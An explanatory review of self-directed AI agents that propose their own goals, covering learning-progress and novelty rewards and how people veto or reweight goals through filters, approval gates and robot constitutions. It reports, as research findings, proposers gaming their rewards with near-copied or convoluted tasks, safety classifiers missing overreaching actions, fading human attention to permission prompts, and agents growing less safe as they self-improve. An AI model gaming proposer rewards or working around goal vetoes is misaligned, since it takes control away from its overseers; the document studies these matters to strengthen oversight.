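# Vetoing and reweighting the goals an AI agent sets for itself, and whether the agent gains an incentive to resist

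## How agents set their own goals in language

An autotelic agent is a learning system that sets its own goals and practises reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues) describes agents that learn to "represent, generate, select and solve their own problems". The idea comes from developmental robotics, which models robot learning on how children learn through play. For most of the field's history, a goal was a point in a space of positions or features that an engineer had defined beforehand. Many current agents use a language model, and their goals are sentences such as "stack the plates".

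When an agent states its goals as sentences, a person can read each goal before the agent acts on it, and can veto it or reweight it so that the agent practises it more or less often. However, some of these agents earn reward for learning fast or for doing something new, and a veto can reduce that reward. Whether this creates an incentive to resist the veto depends on which part of the system the reward trains, which varies considerably between designs.

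### The loop

A simulated kitchen robot might have four goals: open the drawer, stack the plates, sort the cutlery and heat the pan. A goal proposer, usually a language model, writes this list from a description of the kitchen and a record of what the robot has done before. A goal selector picks one goal to practise next. The policy, which turns the goal and the robot's sensor readings into movements, makes an attempt. A success check scores the attempt 1 or 0. The system then adds the goal and the score to its record, usually updates the policy by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and starts again.

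Real systems use more elaborate versions of these steps. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a robot system called RATs. A language model reads the scene, a library of skills and a memory of past failures, then writes a pool of candidate tasks. The selector picks the candidate that scores highest for novelty and suitable difficulty. Other language models write the control code, run it, check the result step by step and diagnose failures. Code that worked is added to the library. RATs never retrains the underlying model, so everything it learns is stored in the record. After this play phase, it succeeded on 43.8 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, against 23.2 per cent for a simpler coding agent that had not played.

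### Learning progress

Learning progress is the change in the agent's success rate on a goal over a recent period:

$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)$$

Here $C_t(g)$ is the success rate on goal $g$ at time $t$, and $N$ is the length of the period. Designers use past improvement to estimate how much the agent would improve with more practice, because nobody can measure that in advance. Many systems take the absolute value of the difference, which also gives priority to goals that the agent is forgetting.

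A selector can then choose each goal with a probability in proportion to its learning progress:

$$P(g) = \frac{LP_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} LP_t(g')}$$

For the kitchen robot, suppose the values are as follows. They add up to 0.50, so each goal's share is its progress divided by 0.50.

| Goal | Learning progress | Share under random choice | Share in proportion to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.10 | 25% | 20% |
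| Stack the plates | 0.05 | 25% | 10% |
| Sort the cutlery | 0.10 | 25% | 20% |
| Heat the pan | 0.25 | 25% | 50% |

The pan gets half of the practice only because the robot's success rate on it rose by 25 percentage points, more than on anything else. Once the robot has mastered the pan, its progress there falls to zero, and so does the pan's share of the practice. Progress is also zero on a goal the robot can never reach.

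With four goals the system can keep a separate tally for each. With tens of thousands it cannot, since the agent will never have tried most of them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, replaced the tallies with a prediction. A language model reads the goal, and a small neural network turns the model's internal representation of it into an expected success rate. Training adjusts both so that the predictions fit the most recent successes and failures. MAGELLAN also stores earlier versions of the predictor's parameters, $\theta$, and can therefore compute

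$$\left| C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g) \right|$$

for any goal at all, tried or untried. Goals with similar representations get similar predictions, so a success on one goal raises the estimate for its neighbours. If the kitchen robot has been getting better at heating the pan, a selector of this kind would probably give "warm the frying pan" a high priority the first time it appeared on the list.

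This similarity is partly learned. Before training, the goals' representations did not group in any useful way. After training, similar goals clustered together, and the impossible ones were separate from the rest. A version that left the language model unchanged did poorly.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants and raises animals, and in which 80 per cent of the goals are impossible. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, the agent using MAGELLAN reached at least 90 per cent success in every category of achievable goal, while agents that chose goals at random or kept a separate tally for each goal did not. On goals absent from training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for separate tallies, which have to assume zero for any new goal. Tallies over groups of goals drawn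 up by an expert were about as accurate (0.09) and led to faster learning, so MAGELLAN's advantage over them is mainly that it doesn't need the expert. The language model was tiny by current standards, at 248 million parameters, and the team advises against extrapolating the results to real-world settings.

MAGELLAN also chooses goals at random, all of the time at first and a fifth of the time by the end. The kitchen example leaves out these random choices. With them included at the final rate, the pan's share would be 45 per cent instead of 50, and no goal's share would ever fall to zero.

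### Novelty and learnability

A novelty reward pays for goals or outcomes unlike those already in the record. The simplest version counts. If $n(g)$ is the number of times a goal has come up before, the reward is

$$r_{\text{novelty}}(g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n(g)}}$$

RATs averages a term of this form over every pairing of object and skill that a task needs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) pays a bonus of the same shape to a trained proposer, and the bonus shrinks each time the same proposal recurs. Counting only works if the system can tell when two goals are the same. The alternative is to turn each text into a vector and measure its distance from the nearest earlier one, as *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) does for agents' attempts at engineering problems:

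$$r_{\text{novelty}}(g) = \min_{j} \left( 1 - \cos(v_g, v_j) \right)$$

where $v_g$ is the vector for the new goal and the $v_j$ are the vectors for earlier ones.

The designer sets a weight that determines how much novelty counts relative to the task. *Venture* (2026) adds a novelty term to a robot's task reward, although it rewards unfamiliar states rather than unfamiliar goals, and sets the weight so that an episode's novelty is worth a tenth of one success. With a different starting point for the running statistics behind the novelty score, an episode's novelty was projected to be worth 2.3 to 2.9 times one success. The robot could then get more reward by seeking out unfamiliar states than by doing its task.

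A learnability reward goes to the proposer, for tasks that the agent solves sometimes but not always. In the version from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, the agent attempts each proposed task several times, and if $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer receives

$$r_{\text{learnability}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

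Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to tasks that the agent can only just solve. A task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875, while one solved four times in eight gets 0.5. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses $1 - |2s - 1|$, which peaks when the success rate $s$ is one half and gives the one-in-eight task only 0.25.

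Learnability depends on the agent's success rate at one time, whereas learning progress compares its performance at two times. A task that the agent solves half the time and never gets better at would therefore earn a steady learnability reward but show no learning progress. *CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a related problem, that equally difficult tasks can differ in what they teach. It rewards a task when training on it would move the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems, which approximates learning progress on those problems. In coding self-play, this reward beat the Absolute Zero reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

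### Asking a model what is interesting

None of these formulas rules out pointless goals. A robot could endlessly learn to kick a ball into a net from positions a few centimetres apart. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier system, addresses this by asking a language model which tasks are interesting. One model proposes a task in words, with similar tasks from the archive in its prompt, and a model then writes code for the simulated world and the reward. Before training starts, the system shows a model the new task beside the most similar ones in the archive and asks whether it is interesting, yes or no.

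The prompt lists five grounds for a yes, any one of which is enough: the task is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful according to humans. If the answer is no, the system discards the task. None of these grounds concerns safety. The check works like a veto, but its purpose is to save training time.

Runs with the interestingness checks and the archive produced significantly more varied tasks than runs without either. The automatic success check agreed with human judges only 72.7 per cent of the time. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a model for a similar interestingness check, comparing each new task with the three most similar in its archive.

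### Three designs

In the plainest design the proposer is fixed and the choice is random. A language model that no reward ever changes writes the goals, and the selector draws one from the list with equal chances. Each kitchen goal gets 25 per cent of the practice whatever happens. The policy learns, but neither the list nor the shares respond to how well the learning goes, except where the proposer reads the record before it writes. (AutoRT, Google DeepMind's system for fleets of robots, also relies on a fixed language model for its proposals.)

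A fixed proposer can also work with a selector that follows learning progress. The shares in the kitchen then become 20, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and shift as the robot learns. MAGELLAN uses this kind of selector, although its goals come from a ready-made set instead of a proposer. Training pushes MAGELLAN's predictor to forecast success accurately, not to make forecasts that would bring the agent more progress.

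The remaining design trains the proposer by reward. In Absolute Zero, a single language model is both proposer and solver. As proposer, it typically writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output and reject broken proposals. As solver, it works out whichever part of the program, input and output is missing. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, the proposer earns the learnability reward, and either role loses a full point for a badly formatted response. Both rewards update the same parameters. Over time, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of task that earned high rewards.

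*Explorer-Zero* applies this design to a simulated household. Its proposer carries out a task it has devised, saves the resulting state as the success check and describes the task in words. It earns reward for tasks of suitable difficulty, for the number of intermediate steps it marks and for the variety of its actions, but earns nothing if the proposal is invalid. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, agents trained this way beat the strongest rival self-play method by 18.67 percentage points.

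Rewarding the proposer changes what it writes, sometimes in ways the designers did not want. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer rewarded only for medium difficulty often drifts towards ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that merely look hard. *CompassPlay* gives a clearer example from theorem proving. Its proposer saw a solved theorem and earned reward for new problems whose proofs would train the solver in the same direction as that theorem's proof. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of its eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem, many with only the names changed. Under a plain difficulty reward in the same set-up, the figure fell below 1 per cent, so the copying came from the reward rather than a habit of the model. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is large. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor suppressed the copying.

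The distinction between fixed and trained proposers is not always clear. When the proposer and solver share parameters, as in Absolute Zero, training only the solver also changes the proposals, even without any reward for proposing. Other systems train the proposer on a mixture of signals. Self-Guided Self-Play, for example, multiplies the difficulty reward by a judge's score.

### What language models choose when left to choose

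With a fixed proposer, the goals on the list depend heavily on the model's existing tendencies and on the prompt. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models and 175 people play a 144-round game in which they freely chose which of six potions to try to brew. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the easy two-ingredient potions and repeated the same choice more often than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 scored well during play but much worse on a surprise test of all the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored in a more human-like way and learned nearly every recipe. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as human participants made little difference to the overall pattern.

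The content of the goals also varies by model. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents built on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. GPT-5 and o3 set up projects in all three of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned each time to philosophical questions about its own nature. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that GPT-4o proposed tasks that were less social, less physical and more abstract than the ones people proposed.

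Newer models in richer environments set themselves a wider range of goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The agents built towers, invented sports, drew pictures with blocks and tested the island's physics, and no two runs went the same way. One agent spent most of its time laying patterns on the ground and never stepped onto a raised platform. Afterwards, the experienced agents generally did better than new ones at assigned tasks such as building a tall tower. The instructions described the agents as curious and easily bored, which may explain some of the variety.

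A small experiment in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) bears most directly on human control. The agent, a four-billion-parameter model that set its own programming tasks, kept returning to textbook exercises such as a calculator, a password generator, and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. When a person asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task sensibly. But it did not save the request to its long-term memory, and the effect soon disappeared. An agent like this could lose a veto given in conversation the same way, without any motive to resist it, unless something outside the agent enforced the veto.

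## Vetoes by filter and by human approval

A veto is a yes-or-no decision about a proposed goal, written as a function $v(g, c)$ of the goal $g$ and the circumstances $c$ in which the agent would pursue it. It equals 1 if the agent may not pursue the goal and 0 if it may. The definition includes circumstances because "pick up the knife" can be harmless in an empty kitchen and dangerous next to a child. The veto is a filter if rules, a classifier or a language model compute the answer, and an approval gate if the goal has to wait for a person's answer.

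A veto leaves the selector with a shorter list. If $P(g)$ is the probability that the selector would have chosen a goal, its probability after the vetoes is

$$P'(g) = \frac{(1 - v(g,c))\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} (1 - v(g',c))\,P(g')}$$

Suppose the kitchen robot's owner vetoes heating the pan, which got half of the practice under a selector that follows learning progress. The drawer then gets 40 per cent of the practice, the plates 20 per cent and the cutlery 40 per cent. If the owner vetoes all four goals, the denominator is zero, and the designer has to decide whether the robot waits or asks the proposer for a new list.

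### Where the veto sits

The earliest place to forbid a goal is in the proposer's instructions, for example "do not propose tasks with sharp objects". This is not strictly a veto, because nothing checks the individual goals. The instruction makes forbidden goals rarer, but the model can still propose one.

A filter placed after generation checks every goal on the list before the selector chooses one. It can block a goal before the agent starts working on it, but it usually has to judge the goal from only a sentence and a description of the scene.

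The last chance for a veto comes just before execution, when the system can check the chosen goal, the plan or each command. The goal "tidy the counter" looks harmless, and perhaps only the plan shows that the tea towel will end up on the hot hob. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks each potentially harmful command from a programming agent against a list of forbidden kinds of action before the command runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could mislead it.

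The check needs to be kept where the agent cannot change or lose it. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes keeping permissions in a separate system that the agent cannot write to and that refuses when a rule is missing. The design has no implementation, but it would prevent the kind of forgetting that Nachkov and colleagues saw.

### Unsafe, impossible or dull

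Many checks on goals are unrelated to safety. OMNI-EPIC discards tasks that a model rates as uninteresting, and other systems discard tasks that the agent cannot do. These checks and safety vetoes are all yes-or-no functions on goals, but they differ in how much they reduce the agent's learning progress. The robot loses no learning progress when a filter removes an unreachable goal, whereas a safety veto on heating the pan removes the goal on which it was improving fastest.

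Feasibility and safety filters also need different updates as a robot's abilities change. A robot that gains a second arm can do tasks that its feasibility filter used to reject, so the designer should relax that filter. The safety filter should still reject touching a hot pan, because the second arm doesn't make the pan any safer.

### What happens after a veto

The simplest system drops the vetoed goal without attempting it or adding anything to the record. A proposer that reads the record therefore has no sign of the veto and may write the same goal again. Most systems then draw another goal from the list and spend the practice time on that. The remaining goals could include "warm the skillet", if the filter didn't recognise it as the same goal.

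If the proposer is trained with a reward, the designer must also decide what reward a vetoed proposal gets. The system can leave the proposal out of training, give it zero reward or subtract a penalty. Explorer-Zero already gives invalid proposals zero reward, and Absolute Zero penalises badly formatted ones. Zero reward and a penalty can both change what the proposer writes later, whereas a proposal left out of training contributes no update.

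The system can also give the proposer a reason for the refusal. When a command is blocked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process. Giving a reason makes it easier for an agent to comply, but it also reveals information about what the filter allows.

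### AutoRT

AutoRT was an early test, outside the laboratory, of a filter on goals that robots set for themselves. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first system, to their knowledge, in which robots controlled by language models drove around real buildings, proposed their own goals and acted on them.

Each robot drove to a spot near some objects. A vision-language model described the scene and named five objects in it, and a language model then wrote a list of tasks. Using a separate prompt, a language model either rejected each task with a reason or chose how to carry it out. A task could be carried out by a scripted picking routine, a learned policy called RT-2, or a person operating the robot by remote control. The system then drew one of the accepted tasks at random.

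Both the proposer and the filter had a written "robot constitution" in their prompts. It began with three rules adapted from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in order of priority: the robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but the team swapped them because people's requests were endangering the robots more than the robots were endangering people. Other rules prohibited tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and still others ruled out loads heavier than a book and tasks that needed two arms.

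Over seven months in four office buildings, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts, with more than 20 running at once at the peak. One person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight when the robots stayed in one place.

To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks proposed in a sample of 64 scenes. They judged 31 of them unsuitable, and the filter rejected 17 of those, or 55 per cent. It also rejected 28 of the 228 suitable tasks. Filtering raised the share of suitable tasks only from 88 to 93 per cent. Because "unsuitable" covers both unsafe and infeasible tasks, the 55 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous goals the filter stopped. The examples in the filter's prompt also mix the two, rejecting "pick person" as harmful, "peel the banana" because it takes two hands, and "pick up a shadow" because a shadow isn't an object.

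All 14 tasks that the filter missed were meant for remote control, where the prompt asked for complex and creative tasks. The human operators rejected all 14. Remote control accounted for about 4 per cent of attempts. In the rest, nobody had to approve each task, but the robots mostly did simple picking, for which the sample contained no misses. They also had physical safeguards, including force limits, an emergency stop and, unless the area was barricaded, a supervisor who kept them in sight. Staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand.

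The team then tested five harder scenes, which contained people, sharp items or lifelike toy animals. They varied the proposer's instructions and whether the filter had the constitution.

| Proposer's instructions | Suitable tasks before filtering | Suitable tasks after a filter with the constitution | Unsuitable tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
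| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

A filter without the constitution caught at most 29 per cent of the unsuitable tasks, far fewer than with it. Adding its written rules to the proposer's instructions also raised the share of suitable tasks from 18 to 70 per cent before any filtering.

The filter caught a smaller share of violations as the proposer's instructions improved, probably because a proposer given the rules leaves out the obvious violations and the rest are harder to spot. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test with blatantly dangerous proposals overstates how well a filter will do in ordinary use. A filter that relies on the same rules, and perhaps the same kind of model, may also miss the same violations as the proposer.

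In AutoRT, a veto had no consequences for the language model that proposed the task. The team did not fine-tune the model for this role, no reward depended on its proposals, and the system drew from the remaining tasks.

### Robot constitutions after AutoRT

AutoRT's designers wrote its short constitution by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated much longer ones from data. They took photographs of homes and offices and had models add a hazard to each, such as a chainsaw on a table. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene and rules that would prevent the bad ones. To refine a rule, a model invented a case in which the rule gave the wrong answer, rewrote the rule to cover that case, and repeated this several times.

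The team tested these constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The score is how often the model's answers agreed with human judgements. The "hostile" column gives the score when an additional prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution it was given.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Hostile | Average |
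|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal conditions, the best generated constitution added only about four percentage points. It helped far more when the model's own judgement was unreliable. Part of that difference comes from the test, because the model without rules was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, while the others were asked whether it broke the rules. The scores also combine missed dangers with needless refusals, so they are not comparable with AutoRT's catch rate.

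Longer constitutions generally did better, but they are harder for humans to control. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the rules, yet their best constitution runs to about 300,000 characters. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3 per cent, which seems a much better compromise between performance and ease of review. In a live demonstration, one constitution led the checker to forbid cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

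When the checker refuses an instruction, it also names the rule that the instruction breaks, gives a reason and suggests a fix. If the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the fix is to turn the stove off first. In a self-directed agent, a checker like this would also be proposing goals, so its suggestions would need checking too. The team also sketched a separate "safety brain" that would stand between the robot's main model and its body, but did not build it.

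Later work has mostly improved the tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds video and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model in the 2025 study broke the constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Extra training in reasoning about safety improved the results.

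*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before it acts, and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* argues that passing such a test does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

### How much a person can judge

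An approval gate replaces the filter with a person, and the first limit is that person's time. AutoRT's prompts asked for three tasks at a time for scripted picking and ten for the other methods, which made roughly 260,000 proposals over the whole project. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 720 hours to review them all, or about 214 hours to review only the task drawn for each attempt.

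The project produced about 6,650 distinct instructions, so approving each of them once would take less than 20 hours. But a single approval is enough only if a goal that is safe in one situation is safe in all of them. Sermanet and colleagues point out that taking a chainsaw to a table leg may be right for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

The other limit is attention, and the best evidence comes from programming agents that ask permission for each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users check them. In a more informative controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous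 command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Repetition probably explains the drop, although people who got through that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful professionals might refuse more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the automatic alternative.

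That alternative also makes mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3 per cent of individual commands. The higher rate for plans is encouraging for vetoes on goals, because a self-chosen goal is more like a plan than a shell command. It is short and readable, and it comes up less often, so people may pay more attention to it. But users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many dangerous plans they catch.

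In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse over time. Agents produce plans and explanations faster than a person can examine them. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and those who stop doing the work themselves gradually lose the skill to spot errors. If developers then train agents on the approvals, they reward proposals that tired reviewers find easy to approve. This is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other uses of automation, but the drop in attention during Anthropic's study fits the argument.

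Their remedies include reviewing related actions in batches, having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and scheduling breaks and rotations. Another approach is to ask less often. In the mixed mode of Yang's design, the agent handles routine, reversible decisions, and high-impact ones go to the owner. This saves attention for the goals that matter most, but those goals still have to be identified. If a filter does this, a dangerous goal that it misclassifies as routine never reaches a person.

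### Agents with no human veto

Much current research is on agents designed to run without human involvement. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, reviews systems that improve through their own experience and run without any human "annotation, verdict, or approval" once started. Absolute Zero is one of the survey's examples of self-evolution by self-play. AutoRT would not qualify, because its operators rejected tasks and supplied some of the movements. The definition allows checkers and judges that people set up before the start, so a self-evolving agent can have a filter but cannot require human approval while it runs.

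Jiang finds that safety has declined with every kind of self-modification researchers have examined, including changes to the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Most of this evidence concerns text and code. The only agent in it that works from screen images is SEAgent, which learns to use software by practising tasks. Its rate of unsafe completions on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks, rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. In other experiments, agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later high-risk tasks. A veto on dangerous practice goals would not have prevented this, because the practice goals were harmless.

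None of these results comes from comparing the same agent with and without a human veto, so they do not show that an approval gate would have stopped the decline. Jiang treats it as an open question whether an agent can stay safe across rounds of self-improvement without any human input.

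## Reweighting goals instead of forbidding them

A person who doesn't want to forbid a goal can have the agent practise it less. Each goal gets a weight, $w(g,c)$, which is zero or more and can depend on the circumstances $c$, as a veto can. The selector then chooses goals in proportion to weight times learning progress:

$$P_w(g) = \frac{w(g,c)\,LP_t(g)}{\sum_{g'} w(g',c)\,LP_t(g')}$$

A weight of 1 leaves a goal's priority unchanged, a weight above 1 raises it, and a weight of 0 is a veto. Setting $w = 1 - v$ turns this formula into the one for vetoes.

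Suppose the kitchen robot's owner will let it spend some of its practice on heating the pan, but not half, and gives that goal a weight of 0.2. The goal's learning progress of 0.25 then counts as 0.05, and the four values add up to 0.30 instead of 0.50.

| Goal | Learning progress | Share with no weights | Share with weight 0.2 on the pan | Share with a veto on the pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.10 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
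| Stack the plates | 0.05 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| Sort the cutlery | 0.10 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| Heat the pan | 0.25 | 50% | 17% | 0% |

The pan's share falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, rather than to a fifth of its original value (10 per cent), because cutting the pan's priority also shrinks the total that the selector divides by. The weight multiplies the pan's odds against the other three goals combined, so they go from even to one to five. To bring the share down to 10 per cent, the owner would need a weight of about 0.11.

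### A low weight is not a limit

The pan's share also depends on how fast the robot is learning the other three goals. If the robot nearly masters them, their learning progress might fall to 0.01 each while the pan's stays at 0.25. The pan then gets 0.05 out of 0.08, or about 63 per cent of the practice, even though its weight is still 0.2. An owner who wants the robot to heat the pan at most ten times a day has to set that limit directly.

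Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller weight in *OMNI*, the predecessor of OMNI-EPIC. They asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplied the priority of the boring ones by 0.001. One of their test worlds, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were improving equally fast on all the interesting and boring tasks, and not at all on the hard ones, this weight would cut the boring tasks' share of the total priority from 86 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

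That is close enough to a veto when the aim is to save training time, but perhaps not when the goal is dangerous. With a weight of 0.001, heating the pan would still get 0.1 per cent of the practice, which is about 77 attempts if the robots make 77,000 in total, as AutoRT's did.

An agent can also practise a goal despite its low weight if it chooses some goals at random. The selector that Gaven and colleagues built chooses goals at random a fifth of the time even late in training. If the designer applied the weights only to learning progress, a kitchen robot with this selector would still spend 5 per cent of its practice on a pan with a weight of zero. At the start of training, when every choice is random, the weight would have no effect. To veto a goal, the designer also has to remove it from the random draw.

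### Changing the practice or changing the proposals

A weight in the selector changes how often the agent practises a goal without changing the proposer's reward. A designer can also multiply the proposer's reward by a weight, which changes what the proposer learns to write. A fixed proposer has no reward to multiply, so the designer can only use the selector's weight.

Suppose the kitchen robot had a trained proposer that earned the learnability reward from Absolute Zero. The robot succeeds in one of eight attempts at heating the pan and in four of eight at stacking the plates, so the proposer earns 0.875 for the pan and 0.5 for the plates. Giving pan goals a weight of 0.2 in the selector doesn't change these rewards, so training continues to favour pan goals even though the selector rarely picks them. It may favour them for longer, because the robot gets little practice with the pan and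 stays bad at it, and the reward is highest for tasks that the robot succeeds at only occasionally. If the designer instead multiplies the reward for pan goals by 0.2, the pan earns 0.175 and training favours the plates.

Multiplying the reward does not keep the robot away from the pan, however, because the system has the robot attempt the goal to measure the success rate. Such attempts are usually harmless in mathematics, but here the robot would heat the pan eight times just to determine how small the proposer's reward should be. For a physically risky goal, a filter or the selector has to act before the system scores the proposal.

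*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied the two controls separately in a coding game modelled on Absolute Zero. A gate admitted a proposed program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The team also varied the rewards. Some solvers were rewarded for the correct output, and others for giving the same answer as most of their other attempts, right or wrong. With the gate on, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent before training to between 67 and 71 per cent under all three combinations of rewards. With the gate off, it ended below 1 per cent under all four.

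They then made the gate leak, so that it admitted each invalid program with a fixed probability. This amounts to giving invalid programs a weight between 0 and 1 instead of vetoing them. The strict gate, with no leak, gave the best results. Accuracy was still 65 per cent with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. Even with a 5 per cent leak, the solver's agreement with itself was a much worse guide to whether its answers on the training tasks were right, although test accuracy barely changed. A run that switched from the strict gate to a 5 per cent leak after 150 steps ended at 48 per cent, against 69 per cent for a run that kept the strict gate.

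The leak experiments are a hard case because they used the reward for agreement, which does not correct a solver that is consistently wrong. In a simpler programming language where every program has a single definite output, solvers rewarded for correct answers did not collapse without the gate. The gate also checked whether programs were valid, not whether they were dangerous. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a small weight does only a little harm.

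### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled experiment on multiplying a proposer's reward. Its method, Self-Guided Self-Play, trains a model to prove theorems in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The team aimed to solve as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 problems, most originally written for school, competition or undergraduate mathematics.

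One seven-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, provided the starting point for a proposer, a solver and a guide. In each round, the proposer looked at every problem the solver had not yet solved and wrote a simpler, related problem for each. The solver made eight attempts at every problem, old and new, and Lean checked the proofs. The guide then scored each new problem, and the proposer's reward was

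$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The solve-rate reward, $R_{\text{solve}}$, is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the round. Otherwise it is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate. The guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

Relevance to the unsolved problem runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions that the proof doesn't need, and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero, however relevant the problem is. For example, a problem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 6. If its conclusion were several unrelated statements joined by "or", it would score zero. The guide's score is therefore a graded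 weight that falls to zero when the conclusion is too complex.

Bailey and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical run in which the proposer earned only the solve-rate reward. Without the guide, the proposer gradually drifted towards long, convoluted problems. More than 80 per cent of its problems ended up with "or" conclusions, compared with under 10 per cent in the source set, and its average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as the source set's. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the source set.

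The drop in "or" conclusions is partly built into the experiment, because the guide gives most of them low scores or zero. The team had also tuned the guide's instructions by hand to mark down flawed problems like those they saw in a long trial run. The result shows that the multiplied reward steered the proposer as intended, even away from problems that earned a good solve-rate reward, but it doesn't show that the guide would catch a flaw nobody had anticipated.

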